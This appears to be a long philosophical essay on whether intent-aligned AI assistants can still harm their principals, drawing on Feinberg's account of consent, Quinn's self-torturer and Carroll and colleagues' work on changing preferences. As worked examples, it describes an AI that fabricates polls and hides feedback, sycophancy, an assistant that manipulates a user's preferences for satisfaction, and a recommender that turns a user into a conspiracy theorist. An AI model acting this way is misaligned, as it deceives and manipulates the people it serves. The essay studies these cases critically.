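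Aversion to causing harm can also lead to more deaths. If treatment 2 improved to cure 81% of patients and kill 19%, an AI with λ = 1 would still choose treatment 1, and ten more patients in every thousand would die than with treatment 2. With three or more options, comparisons of harm can be circular. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A.

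Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that these preferences are coherent if we rank complete descriptions of what would happen under every option, rather than only the results of the option chosen. They think whether the preferences are also sensible depends on the situation. In an example they discuss from Gelman and Mikhaeil, a player of Russian roulette gives a life that the safer choice saves half the weight of a life it ends, and so chooses a 1 in 6 chance of death over a 1 in 7 chance, which is absurd. But suppose a judge finds that 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest under cash bail, compared with 83% if released without it, and that bail would cause the rearrest of 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge using the same weights would release them without bail, which is reasonable.

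Someone who asks an AI to help her survive an illness is more like the roulette player than the judge. If she cares only about living, an AI that gives extra weight to deaths it causes will serve her worse. If she minds losses caused by her assistant more than losses from bad luck, as an investor might, that attitude is part of what she wants. An intent-aligned AI would try to find out how strong it is, rather than use a value of λ that someone else chose.

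### The value of waiting

An irreversible choice is often less dangerous if the AI can wait for more information. Suppose that selling a house is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that nobody can undo the sale. Selling now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2

Now suppose that waiting a month costs 1 and reveals which of the two it is. The owner then sells only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

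0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = +5

An AI that compared only selling today (+2) with never selling (0) would sell. It would miss what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Here that value is 4 before subtracting the cost of the delay, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than 4.

Some choices can be partly reversed. If the owner could sell now and later undo the sale at a cost of k, selling now would be worth 6 − 0.4k, which is more than the 5 from waiting when k is below 2.5. Waiting is also less attractive when the owner may learn nothing from it. If there is only a 25% chance of learning anything during the month, waiting is worth +2, the same as selling at once.

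Option value helps defend the sufficiency claim for many irreversible choices. A competent assistant would include it in its calculation, and might have suggested that the woman rent out her house for a year, or lend her brother a smaller sum first. But it doesn't help with the million bets, where nobody learns anything by waiting.

Waiting is a sensible precaution, but most owners also end up slightly worse off than if the AI had sold immediately. If a million owners wait the month, about 400,000 avoid a loss of 10. The other 600,000 learn that they should have sold at once, and each has lost 1 by waiting.

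### Reversible according to whom

Wei Dai argued that what counts as irreversible depends on the principal's values. Dai therefore thought the simpler rule of avoiding irreversible, high-impact actions until the AI understands those values could work only if the AI was already fairly sure of them.

The calculation above has the same weakness, because it assumes that an owner who waits and then does not sell has lost only 1. Suppose the woman waits a month, and in that time her brother runs out of money and has to close. If she mainly values her savings, waiting kept her options open. If she mainly values having stood by him when he needed her, the delay is as irreversible as selling the house where her children grew up would have been.

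An assistant that does not know which matters more to her cannot follow the rule, because one of her possible values rules out selling and the other rules out waiting. It has to ask her before the month ends which loss she would find harder to live with.

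## Whether harms the principal asked for count against the AI

Suppose the assistant asks the woman which loss would be harder to live with, and she answers that she could bear to lose the house but not to let her brother down. It sells the house, and the restaurant closes. A defender of the sufficiency claim can now say that the loss is her own affair, because she knew the risk and gave the order. The argument runs as follows:

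1. The sufficiency claim is about what the AI does.
2. A harm that flows from the principal's own choice is the principal's doing and not the AI's.
3. So such a harm lies outside the claim and cannot count against it.

If this exemption argument worked without restriction, it would excuse the AI in nearly every case so far, since the father chose the date in June and the man of 25 chose to stop his pension. Hubinger's definition of impact alignment rules out every action we would judge bad, even if the principal requested it. The assistant did transfer the money, so the woman's request helps the defender only if it changes how we judge the transfer. Whether the request should change our judgment depends on the second premise.

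### What consent removes

The old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that nobody is wronged by what they consent to, seems to support that premise. In *Harm to Self*, a book about when the law may protect people from their own choices, the philosopher Feinberg (1986) distinguishes two senses of "harm". Harming people can mean setting back their interests, or it can mean wronging them by violating their rights. Consent removes the wrong but leaves the setback. A boxer who agreed to a fight isn't wronged when his opponent breaks his nose, but the injury still sets back his interests.

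The maxim therefore supports the conclusion that the assistant did not wrong the woman. She may still be worse off, and the assistant may have helped to make her so. In Feinberg's example, A profits from B's voluntary but foolish consent. B cannot complain that A wronged him, but A may have to answer to his own conscience and to the judgment of third parties. If A says that he was only the instrument of B's will, Feinberg replies, following John Kleinig, that A chose to be that instrument and is responsible for the choice.

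Feinberg is mainly worried about exploitation here, but the restaurant assistant gained nothing from the sale. We would judge it more harshly if its developer took a commission on every house it sold. With or without a commission, the "we" in Hubinger's definition includes third parties, and the woman's consent does not settle what they should think.

Feinberg's question is also narrower than the defender needs, because he asks only what the state may forbid. A law against the sale would override the woman's choice, but an assistant that declined to help would leave her free to call an estate agent. So one can consistently believe that no law should stop her and that a good assistant would have refused to help.

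### Overriding a choice and checking it

Feinberg distinguishes hard from soft paternalism. Hard paternalism protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or long enough to find out whether it is. Feinberg accepts only the soft version, and doubts that it is really paternalism. *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* (2005) sums up his position as the view that harm people do to themselves by a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

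In one of Feinberg's examples, B agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and ill-informed. A soft paternalist would stop the deal for the night. If B agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, the soft paternalist lets it go ahead, however unwise it looks. An AI could likewise hold a late-night order for a sports car until morning, then place it if the principal still wants the car. Cancelling the order because the car is poor value would override the principal's choice.

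It is harder to say how voluntary a choice must be. Feinberg lists what a perfectly voluntary choice would require, including freedom from coercion, manipulation, ignorance, fatigue, strong passion, pain and severe time pressure. Hardly any real choice would meet all these requirements, and some of them make no sense in some settings. A headache may cast doubt on someone's consent to a contract, but not on a decision to take an aspirin. If every false belief about consequences made a choice involuntary, nobody who bet expecting to win and then lost would have bet voluntarily. So the 100,000 people who lost their bets may have chosen the risk just as freely as the winners did.

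Feinberg raises the standard as the possible harm becomes graver, more likely or harder to reverse. If B is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, A may tell him but has no right to stop him. If B is pouring arsenic on his eggs, A must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing. By this standard, a bare "yes" is enough for a ten-dollar order but not for the sale of a house.

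### When the exemption is plausible

The exemption is most plausible when the principal is informed, is choosing freely and has selected the harmful means.

Being informed matters because a person can agree to an act without accepting its risks. Feinberg discusses a lender who voluntarily hands over money to someone who never intends to repay it, but does not voluntarily take on the risk of being cheated. Similarly, the man who had his loft insulated chose the material but never accepted a risk of lung disease, since nobody knew there was one. The exemption does not cover his case, even though it is hard to blame his assistant.

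People can also know about a risk without fully appreciating it. Feinberg describes someone who knows that heroin is addictive but has only a "dim cognitive awareness" of what addiction involves. Feinberg suggests that talking to advanced addicts might help. If the person still wants the drug after fully appreciating the danger, he counts the choice as voluntary. The young man who stopped his pension contributions may likewise know the figures for his old age without fully appreciating what they mean.

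Whether a choice is voluntary depends partly on what we compare it with. Feinberg imagines a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to reduce the sentence to ten years if he spends a year as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment, and he agrees. Compared with a choice made in ordinary life, his consent is not voluntary, because the alternative is decades in a prison he hates. If we take his imprisonment as given, his consent may be voluntary, as long as nobody threatened, drugged or misled him.

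An assistant could face the same ambiguity. A tenant who will lose his flat on Friday asks it to arrange a loan at very high interest. The assistant did not cause his situation, and refusing might leave him homeless, so it may be right to treat his request as a real choice. But if the debt later ruins him, the ruin is less plausibly his own doing than if he had borrowed for a holiday.

The last condition concerns who chose the harmful step. The woman in the restaurant case told her assistant to sell the house. If she had only asked it to help her brother and it had proposed the sale, she might still have said yes, but the idea would not have been hers. Feinberg calls a request "consent" in the strong sense and permission "consent" in the weak sense. Either can release the other party from a duty not to act, so the assistant need not wrong her in either version. But the defender's premise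 is about whose doing the harm is, and the assistant has a larger part in it if it proposed the sale. If it had sold the house without telling her, she would have chosen only the goal of helping her brother.

Assistants often act without instructions, guessing what their principals would want. Feinberg does not count a person's likes and desires as consent. When there is no chance to ask, he accepts the best available evidence of what that person would say. He rejects the idea that people have consented to whatever a perfectly rational person would agree to in their place. This limits the exemption for the robots studied by Milli and colleagues, which disobey an order when they estimate that another action would serve the person better. If such a robot books an expensive hotel room against its owner's orders, the exemption does not cover the bill, because the owner did not choose it.

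### What the AI knows and the principal does not

Even when the principal picks the means, the AI may understand the risks far better. Suppose selling the house is worth +30 to the woman if the restaurant survives and −60 if it closes. She thinks the chance of closure is 20%. Her assistant has analysed thousands of similar restaurants and has good reason to put it at 90%.

| | Chance of closure | Average value of selling |
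|---|---|---|
| The gamble she thinks she is taking | 20% | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60 = +12 |
| The gamble the assistant expects | 90% | 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 60 = −51 |

If the assistant sells without telling her this, she gets a gamble she never chose. Her order still helps explain her loss, but so does the assistant's silence. The second premise of the exemption argument looks false, because the harm is not her doing alone.

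Whether the assistant's estimate would change her mind matters more than how far it is from her own. With these values, selling is worthwhile as long as the chance of closure is below one in three. If the assistant's estimate were 30%, she would be wrong about the odds but would still want to sell. Feinberg draws on Aristotle's distinction between choosing *in* ignorance, where knowing the truth would have made no difference, and choosing *by reason of* ignorance, where it would have changed the choice. Only the second kind seriously weakens the exemption. But the assistant may not be able to tell which applies to the woman until it gives her the figure.

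Feinberg argues that a choice to take a dangerous course is also less voluntary than it first appeared if the person doesn't know that an equally convenient and effective course carries much less risk. Once told, the person will probably switch, but if they don't, a soft paternalist must normally let them proceed. If the assistant knew of a cheap loan scheme that could have saved the restaurant without selling the house, and didn't mention it, the woman chose between fewer options than she really had.

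An AI that merely disagrees with its principal's priorities has no such special knowledge. In *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism*, someone deceives a smoker named Sally for her own good, overriding the weight she gives to the reasons for and against smoking. If the restaurant assistant thinks that family loyalty is not worth a house, it too is disagreeing about what matters, and its disagreement does not make the decision any less the woman's own.

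Two defences of the sufficiency claim conflict because they rely on different assumptions about what the AI knows. The competence reply relies on a good AI often knowing more than its principal and so catching mistakes, while the exemption argument works best when the AI knows nothing relevant that the principal doesn't. The exemption therefore usually covers a highly competent AI only if it tells the principal what it knows, which is the warning that the competence reply already requires. The exemption is then most useful for people who understand the warning and go ahead anyway, such as the kidney donor.

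### Two kinds of stockbroker

We already expect different things from people who carry out orders and people who give advice. Suppose a client tells her stockbroker to put $40,000, most of her savings, into a single mining company, and the shares collapse. If the broker only executes orders, few people would blame him, because she picked the company and knew he would not assess it for her.

Suppose instead that she had asked him how to invest the money, and he had recommended the mining company. She might have agreed to the purchase in the same words, but we would hold him largely responsible because he chose the means that harmed her. An adviser has to recommend what suits the client, given her age, her savings and how soon she will need the money, and she relied on him to do that.

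A broker who offers only execution tells clients this in advance, so they know to get advice elsewhere. That is a large part of why they are responsible for the results. But even he would look bad if he had read that morning that a mining company's only mine had flooded, could see that his client hadn't heard, and placed her order for its shares without telling her.

An AI assistant can act as both kinds of broker within a few minutes. If the woman asks whether backing the restaurant is a good idea and gets an encouraging answer, the assistant has advised her, even if her next message is a plain order to sell. If a developer built an assistant that only executes orders, and told users so, the exemption would cover much more of what it did. But an assistant that kept quiet about something like the flooded mine would hardly be intent aligned.

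### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, by Shah and colleagues, the categories of harm don't depend on whether the person harmed consented. Misalignment is harm that the AI knowingly causes and the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the AI causes unknowingly, that the developer did not intend, and that the user did not ask for or intend. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately gets the AI to cause against the developer's intent. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

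Applied to requests that hurt the person who makes them, these definitions give quite different results:

| Case | What the developer intended | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A man who feels guilty asks for the most miserable job available, in order to suffer | The AI should not help users harm themselves | Misuse |
| The restaurant assistant foresees the woman's ruin and sells | The AI should protect users from ruin | Misalignment |
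| The restaurant assistant does not foresee it and sells | The AI should protect users from ruin | Mistake |
| The restaurant assistant foresees it and sells | The AI should carry out any lawful request that a user confirms | None of the four |

In the middle two cases, the woman asked for the sale but did not ask for or intend her ruin, so her request does not make the harm misuse. In the first case, the man does intend the harm, which makes him both the adversary and the victim. The remedies that Shah and colleagues propose for misuse, such as monitoring and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, are better suited to dealing with an attacker than with someone who needs help.

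They also define "knowing" broadly. An AI counts as knowing about a harm if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, even if the AI could not state that reason. Joking about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral is a mistake rather than misalignment. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, counts as misalignment, even though the user may welcome every answer.

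Shah and colleagues do not propose disregarding people's wishes as the solution. In another of their examples of misalignment, an AI believes it has found the best layout for a new city. It knows that most people would dislike the plan but thinks they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls and hides negative feedback. The AI is relying on the imaginary consent that Feinberg rejects.

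Shah and colleagues list AI companions that distract people from more genuine relationships among the structural risks, which they leave for others to address. But a person who spends every evening with a companion and loses touch with friends might have avoided the harm by changing that one habit, so the case fits the paper's examples of structural risks better than its definition of them.

Classifying a harm as misuse does not make it less likely. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, although they think alignment need not do so in principle. Their paper is about far larger disasters than one man's choice of job, but a faithful and capable AI also increases the risk to him, because it would find a job that makes him more miserable than any he could have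 found himself.

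## Requests endorsed one by one and regretted as a whole

The exemption argument depends on a harmful step that the principal chose. Every case so far has included one. The woman in the restaurant case ordered the sale, and the man of 25 stopped his pension contributions. But a long series of requests can also leave a principal worse off when no single request stands out as the mistake. She wants each one when she makes it, and her preferences never change, yet she regrets the series as a whole. This differs from the regret some users feel after sending a single message that an AI wrote for them.

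A principal can regret a series of requests she endorsed one by one because each does her a small harm later, which she overlooks. She can also regret the series when she overlooks nothing and still prefers every step.

### Costs that fall on later tasks

Suppose a woman who runs a small business will receive 300 emails from clients this year. Each reply her assistant writes saves her 1 unit of effort. But she also learns a little less about her clients, so every later email takes her 0.01 units more effort, whether she answers it herself or briefs the assistant.

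For any single email, letting the assistant reply looks better by 1 unit. If she always does so, her total after n emails is

n − 0.01 × n(n − 1) / 2

| Emails delegated | Total |
|---|---|
| 100 | +50.5 |
| 201 | 0 |
| 300 | −148.5 |

Her first request saves 1 unit of effort but adds a total of 2.99 units to later emails. She therefore does best to write the first 200 replies herself and delegate the last 100, when few emails remain to be affected. That leaves her 50.5 units better off than if she had delegated none. Delegating only the first 100 would leave her 149.5 units worse off, because each of the other 200 emails would take 1 unit more effort.

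An assistant that looks ahead can work this out on the first day and tell her. She would probably change her request, since she was only trying to save effort. The competence reply therefore handles this case well. But the assistant needs to know roughly how many emails to expect, because if there were only 100, delegating all of them would be best and a warning would waste her money or time.

### Why people do not do the sum

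The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar pattern in 1966 and called it the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) tells the story behind it. In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line lost money and closed in 1959. This dismayed the travellers whose choices had led to the closure, who had never had the chance to decide whether Ithaca should have a railway.

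The woman with the emails harms only herself, unlike Kahn's travellers, who harmed one another. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, call this an "internality", meaning that a person ignores or underweights an effect of her own behaviour on herself. They describe an earlier experiment in which 17 people had ten minutes to earn money by pressing either of two keys, at two cents a press. The wait after each press was always two seconds shorter for key 1 than for key 2, but both waits grew with the share of key 1 presses among the last ten. Someone who pressed only key 1 would earn 67% as much as someone who pressed only key 2. Nobody found the best strategy, and 16 of the 17 pressed key 1 more often than key 2.

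The experimenters had not told them how the waits worked, so one might expect an explanation to solve the problem. In the 1993 experiments, explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly did. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that people may fail to understand a delayed cost, or may understand it and still find the immediate reward too attractive. They represent the weight a person gives to such costs with a number μ, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight. In the email example, it makes a large difference:

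| μ | What she delegates | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 300 emails | −148.5 |
| 0.5 | The last 200 | +1 |
| 1 | The last 100 | +50.5 |

An assistant whose warning moves its principal from 0 to 0.5 has helped her a great deal, but by her own standards she still gives up almost everything she could have gained. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, likewise argue that people's choices about exercise, saving and lottery tickets, which are spread over time, can be predictably worse than they need to be, judged by their own preferences.

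Bad habits can also be self-reinforcing. In an example from Herrnstein and colleagues, a workaholic gets less and less out of time with family and friends, which makes work look better by comparison. The same could happen to the woman if she also became worse at writing replies, since each delegated email would then save her more effort than the last.

### How large the later costs are

The assistant's forecast depends heavily on an invented figure, 0.01. Experiments are needed to find out whether relying on AI does cumulative harm, and how much. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopies, because hospitals already record how often doctors find growths in the bowel. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

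*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This suggests that the doctors had come to rely on the software. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

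A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
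| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

The two studies may not conflict. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with the odds of finding a polyp falling by as much as 24%, and the Polish results with the odds of finding an adenoma falling by as little as 11%. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unassisted work got worse. The effect may fade once doctors no longer have AI.

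That would change the email calculation. If each delegated email made only the next 50 harder to write, it would save 1 unit of effort and add at most 0.5, and the woman would be right to delegate all 300. An assistant that assumed permanent damage would talk her out of something good for her. The colonoscopy studies are also only indirect evidence about principals, because patients suffer most of the harm when a doctor misses a growth.

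The evidence on learning is similarly mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams of two leading international contests. The paper attributes this difference to some people using AI instead of practising and others using it to practise better. The study is observational, so slow improvers may have been more inclined to use AI in the first place. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI help improves people's immediate performance but leaves what they can later do alone unchanged or worse. The size of this effect depends on how the help is designed, and the paper does not claim that AI is already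 eroding learning at scale.

Some cumulative costs are unrelated to skill. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might slowly become lonelier without any single conversation showing it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week randomised trial designed to look for such gradual effects. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 a day each. The trial's outcomes included emotional dependence and problematic use. The paper notes that effects can vary considerably with a person's personality, social life and reasons for using a chatbot, so an assistant could use an average from such a trial only as a rough guide to its own principal. It could learn more about the woman with the emails by occasionally asking her to write a reply herself and checking whether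 it takes her longer.

### Quinn's self-torturer

More measurement would not help if each request were worth making even with full knowledge of where the series leads. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes such a case. A woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down.

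1. She cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next.
2. She would rather have another 10,000 dollars than not.
3. So at every setting, she prefers to turn the dial once more.
4. At setting 1,000 she has 10 million dollars and is in agony, and she would give back all the money to return to setting 0.

Her preferences are circular. She prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but she prefers 0 to 1,000. She knows all this from the start, so an assistant that described the agony to her would tell her nothing new, and she could correctly reply that *this* turn will not put her in agony.

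Quinn thought most of us are like the self-torturer in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples, which include one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette and one more pleasant moment of idleness.

One response to the puzzle is to deny that adjacent settings feel the same. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. The woman first tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. This is evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the money. An AI assistant would be good at keeping such records.

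Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle still arises when every step is identical. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, independently of the others. A smoker may reasonably think that the pleasure of one cigarette is worth that risk. But if he smokes 20 a day for 40 years, he smokes 292,000 cigarettes and his risk of cancer is about 95%, which he would never accept. Yet the trade-off is no worse for the last cigarette than for the first, and he cannot work out where to stop from a record of his experience. If he judges each cigarette separately, he has to smoke all of them or none.

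### Projects that no single step completes or ruins

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book, which have no definite moment of completion. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish the book. On many afternoons the writer would rather read another newspaper article, and doing so once would not stop her from finishing, but if she did it every time she wanted to, she would never finish.

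They argue that such a project requires the author to write often enough over the whole period to finish an acceptable book. To make this possible, it also permits her to write on a given afternoon even when, considering that afternoon alone, she would prefer to do something else. She can act irrationally over a year without acting irrationally on any one day.

The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make a good amount of money and to live without much pain. The first requires her to turn the dial some of the time, but the second permits her to stop even though another turn would bring more money and no noticeable increase in pain. She is rational if she ends up with an acceptable amount of both, and no single setting is the right place to stop.

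This explains why a single offer is different. In one of their examples, Barry already has back pain and can earn $100,000 by taking one injection that makes it imperceptibly worse. There will be no second injection. He should clearly take the money, even if his pain is as bad as the self-torturer's would be at a setting past the point where the self-torturer should have stopped.

### Whether there is a wrong step after all

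Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks the puzzle is a version of the ancient sorites paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, a few grains would be a heap. Most philosophers conclude that the claim is false for some grain, although which grain is unknowable or indeterminate. Elson says the same about the claim that another turn of the dial is always worth it.

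He illustrates this with a precise version in which each setting adds 5 units of value from money and the pain grows by about a third with each turn. The woman does best at setting 10, where she is about 32 units up. The next turn would add 5 units of value from money and nearly 6 of pain. By setting 20 she is more than 200 units down. Real preferences are less exact, so the best setting becomes a range with blurred edges. Before that range she should go on, within it she should pick a setting and stop, and beyond it she has clearly gone too far.

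If Elson is right, a forecast has some use, because an assistant could recognise when its principal was well past the best setting even though it could not identify that setting. But his view has an awkward consequence for Barry. If another turn is a bad bargain for the self-torturer at some level of pain, the same bargain is bad for anyone with her preferences at that level, even if it will never be offered again. Tenenbaum and Raffman avoid this consequence but give less guidance about when to stop, saying only that people manage it all the time, as when someone stops browsing the web early enough to finish a memo. Elson admits that truly imperceptible steps remain a problem for every view, including his.

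### Serving the request or the series

Suppose the self-torturer has an AI assistant that turns the dial for her. Each week it asks whether she is sure, reminds her where the dial leads and does as she says, and after 1,000 weeks she is in agony. The defences of the assistant from earlier sections succeed for every turn. It has corrected no mistake because she has made none. It has no reason to expect an objection, so it is not ignoring her wish not to be harmed. The exemption is most plausible here, since she chose every turn freely and knew where the dial led.

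If she wants only what she asks for each week, her case refutes the sufficiency claim. A defender can answer that she also wants a life without much pain, and that the assistant did nothing to help her have one. This answer assumes less than one that gives her a wish that overrides all others. Anyone can check that she has this further want by asking her to choose one of the 1,001 settings, because she would never choose the last. But the answer doesn't settle which request the assistant should refuse. Whenever it objects, she can correctly reply that one more turn will make no difference she can feel.

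The assistant would do better to discuss the whole series of choices before the first one. Living Economics describes a similar way to remedy Kahn's problem, by offering people the alternatives as one large choice. The assistant could ask the woman with the emails how many of the year's replies she wants it to write, and ask the self-torturer where he wants to end up.

Suppose the self-torturer says she will stop at 25, then asks for one more when she gets there. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks she should keep to her plan, because if she abandons it she can expect to continue to the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree, arguing that if 26 is also acceptable and she prefers it, stopping there is rational, and a rational person can trust herself to stop. They allow that some people may be able to stop only at a planned point, and the experiment with the two keys suggests that people are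 not good at resisting small immediate gains. The assistant can remind her of the plan and then turn the dial to 26. If she has already moved the limit thirty times, the assistant has good evidence that she will not stop by herself, and should tell her so. It would have firmer grounds for refusing if she had asked it at the start to hold her to 25, as in a Ulysses contract.

To do any of this, the assistant must remember what it has already done for her. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who thinks an accident caused his pain and has no reason to expect further offers. He seems rational each time he turns the dial, even though he too ends up in agony. An assistant that begins every conversation without a record of earlier ones is in a similar position. It could decide sensibly on each of the thousand requests, but its developer would have left it unable to see the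 series.

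## When the principal's preferences change along the way

The self-torturer wanted the same two things throughout, money and a life without much pain. But many people's wants change over time, and then it is unclear which wants a faithful assistant should serve.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food.

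If Alice is only hungry, her first instruction works like a Ulysses contract, and the assistant has a good reason to hold her to it. But if she has changed her mind about how much pleasure to give up for her health, the assistant would be enforcing a preference she no longer has.

In a second version of the story, the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but feels no guilt and is truly satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, but she would have been horrified to hear it described at the start.

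Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI is trying to do what H wants, but the definition doesn't specify when H has to want it. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* comes closest when it remarks that an aligned assistant may be wrong about what H wants "at a particular moment in time". This suggests that H's present wants are the ones that count, but the assistant has partly shaped Alice's present wants.

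### A decision process in which the person changes

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has one fixed reward function, which scores every step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the states that the world can be in.
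- Θ, the evaluative states that the person can be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions that the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action a in state s and the person is in θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), one reward function for each θ, which scores a step as a person in that evaluative state would judge it.

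The transition rule T allows an action to change the person as well as the world. Each evaluative state has its own reward function, so the same step can have several scores. A sober man can judge what a bartender should serve him when he is drunk, and he may judge it differently once he is drunk.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is no longer in θ. The decision process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every evaluative state the person could reach. Without this ambiguity, an AI can follow a policy that all the person's possible selves rank highest, but otherwise someone has to decide which self's judgment counts.

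### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is back in his natural state at the next step. The scores are as follows:

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
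| Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he does become one, he wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he later stops being one. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developer scores each step by the state Bob is in at that moment, and Bob starts in his natural state. Over H steps, the totals are:

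- Always doing nothing: 10H
- Always showing conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing conspiracy theories scores 0. Over three steps, showing conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten the scores are 800 and 100. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob at the first opportunity. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

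If Bob's initial, natural state scores every step instead, showing him conspiracy theories costs 100 each time and never pays.

The total depends on scores that either version of Bob could keep raising. If Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could count it as a loss of far more than 100 points, enough that conversion no longer came out ahead. Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could go on like this forever. The total also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. A similar sum made Parfit's addictive drug look like a benefit.

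Adding scores in this way can even produce a result that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone scores the AI's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0 in her ordinary state, but at 25 and 20 once the AI has influenced her. In both states, she would rather the AI did nothing. But over ten steps, inaction earns a total of 50, while influencing her until the last step earns 185. The AI keeps her influenced because she gives higher scores to everything in that state.

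Making the AI less far-sighted would save Bob, since converting him isn't worthwhile over one or two steps. But a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which attracts a click today and erodes the user's trust later. Avoiding this problem was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

### Locking in the preferences someone started with

Scoring the AI's actions by Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. Suppose he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences. The AI then shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he returns to his natural state and wants the AI to stop, it continues, because his initial reward function still assigns −100 to inaction. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

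A more realistic example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. He endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought at the time the developer learns his preferences. The developer then trains the chatbot to do what Charlie would have approved of at that time, so it encourages those patterns even if he would otherwise have begun to question them. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because the chatbot will have spent the month reinforcing his old ones.

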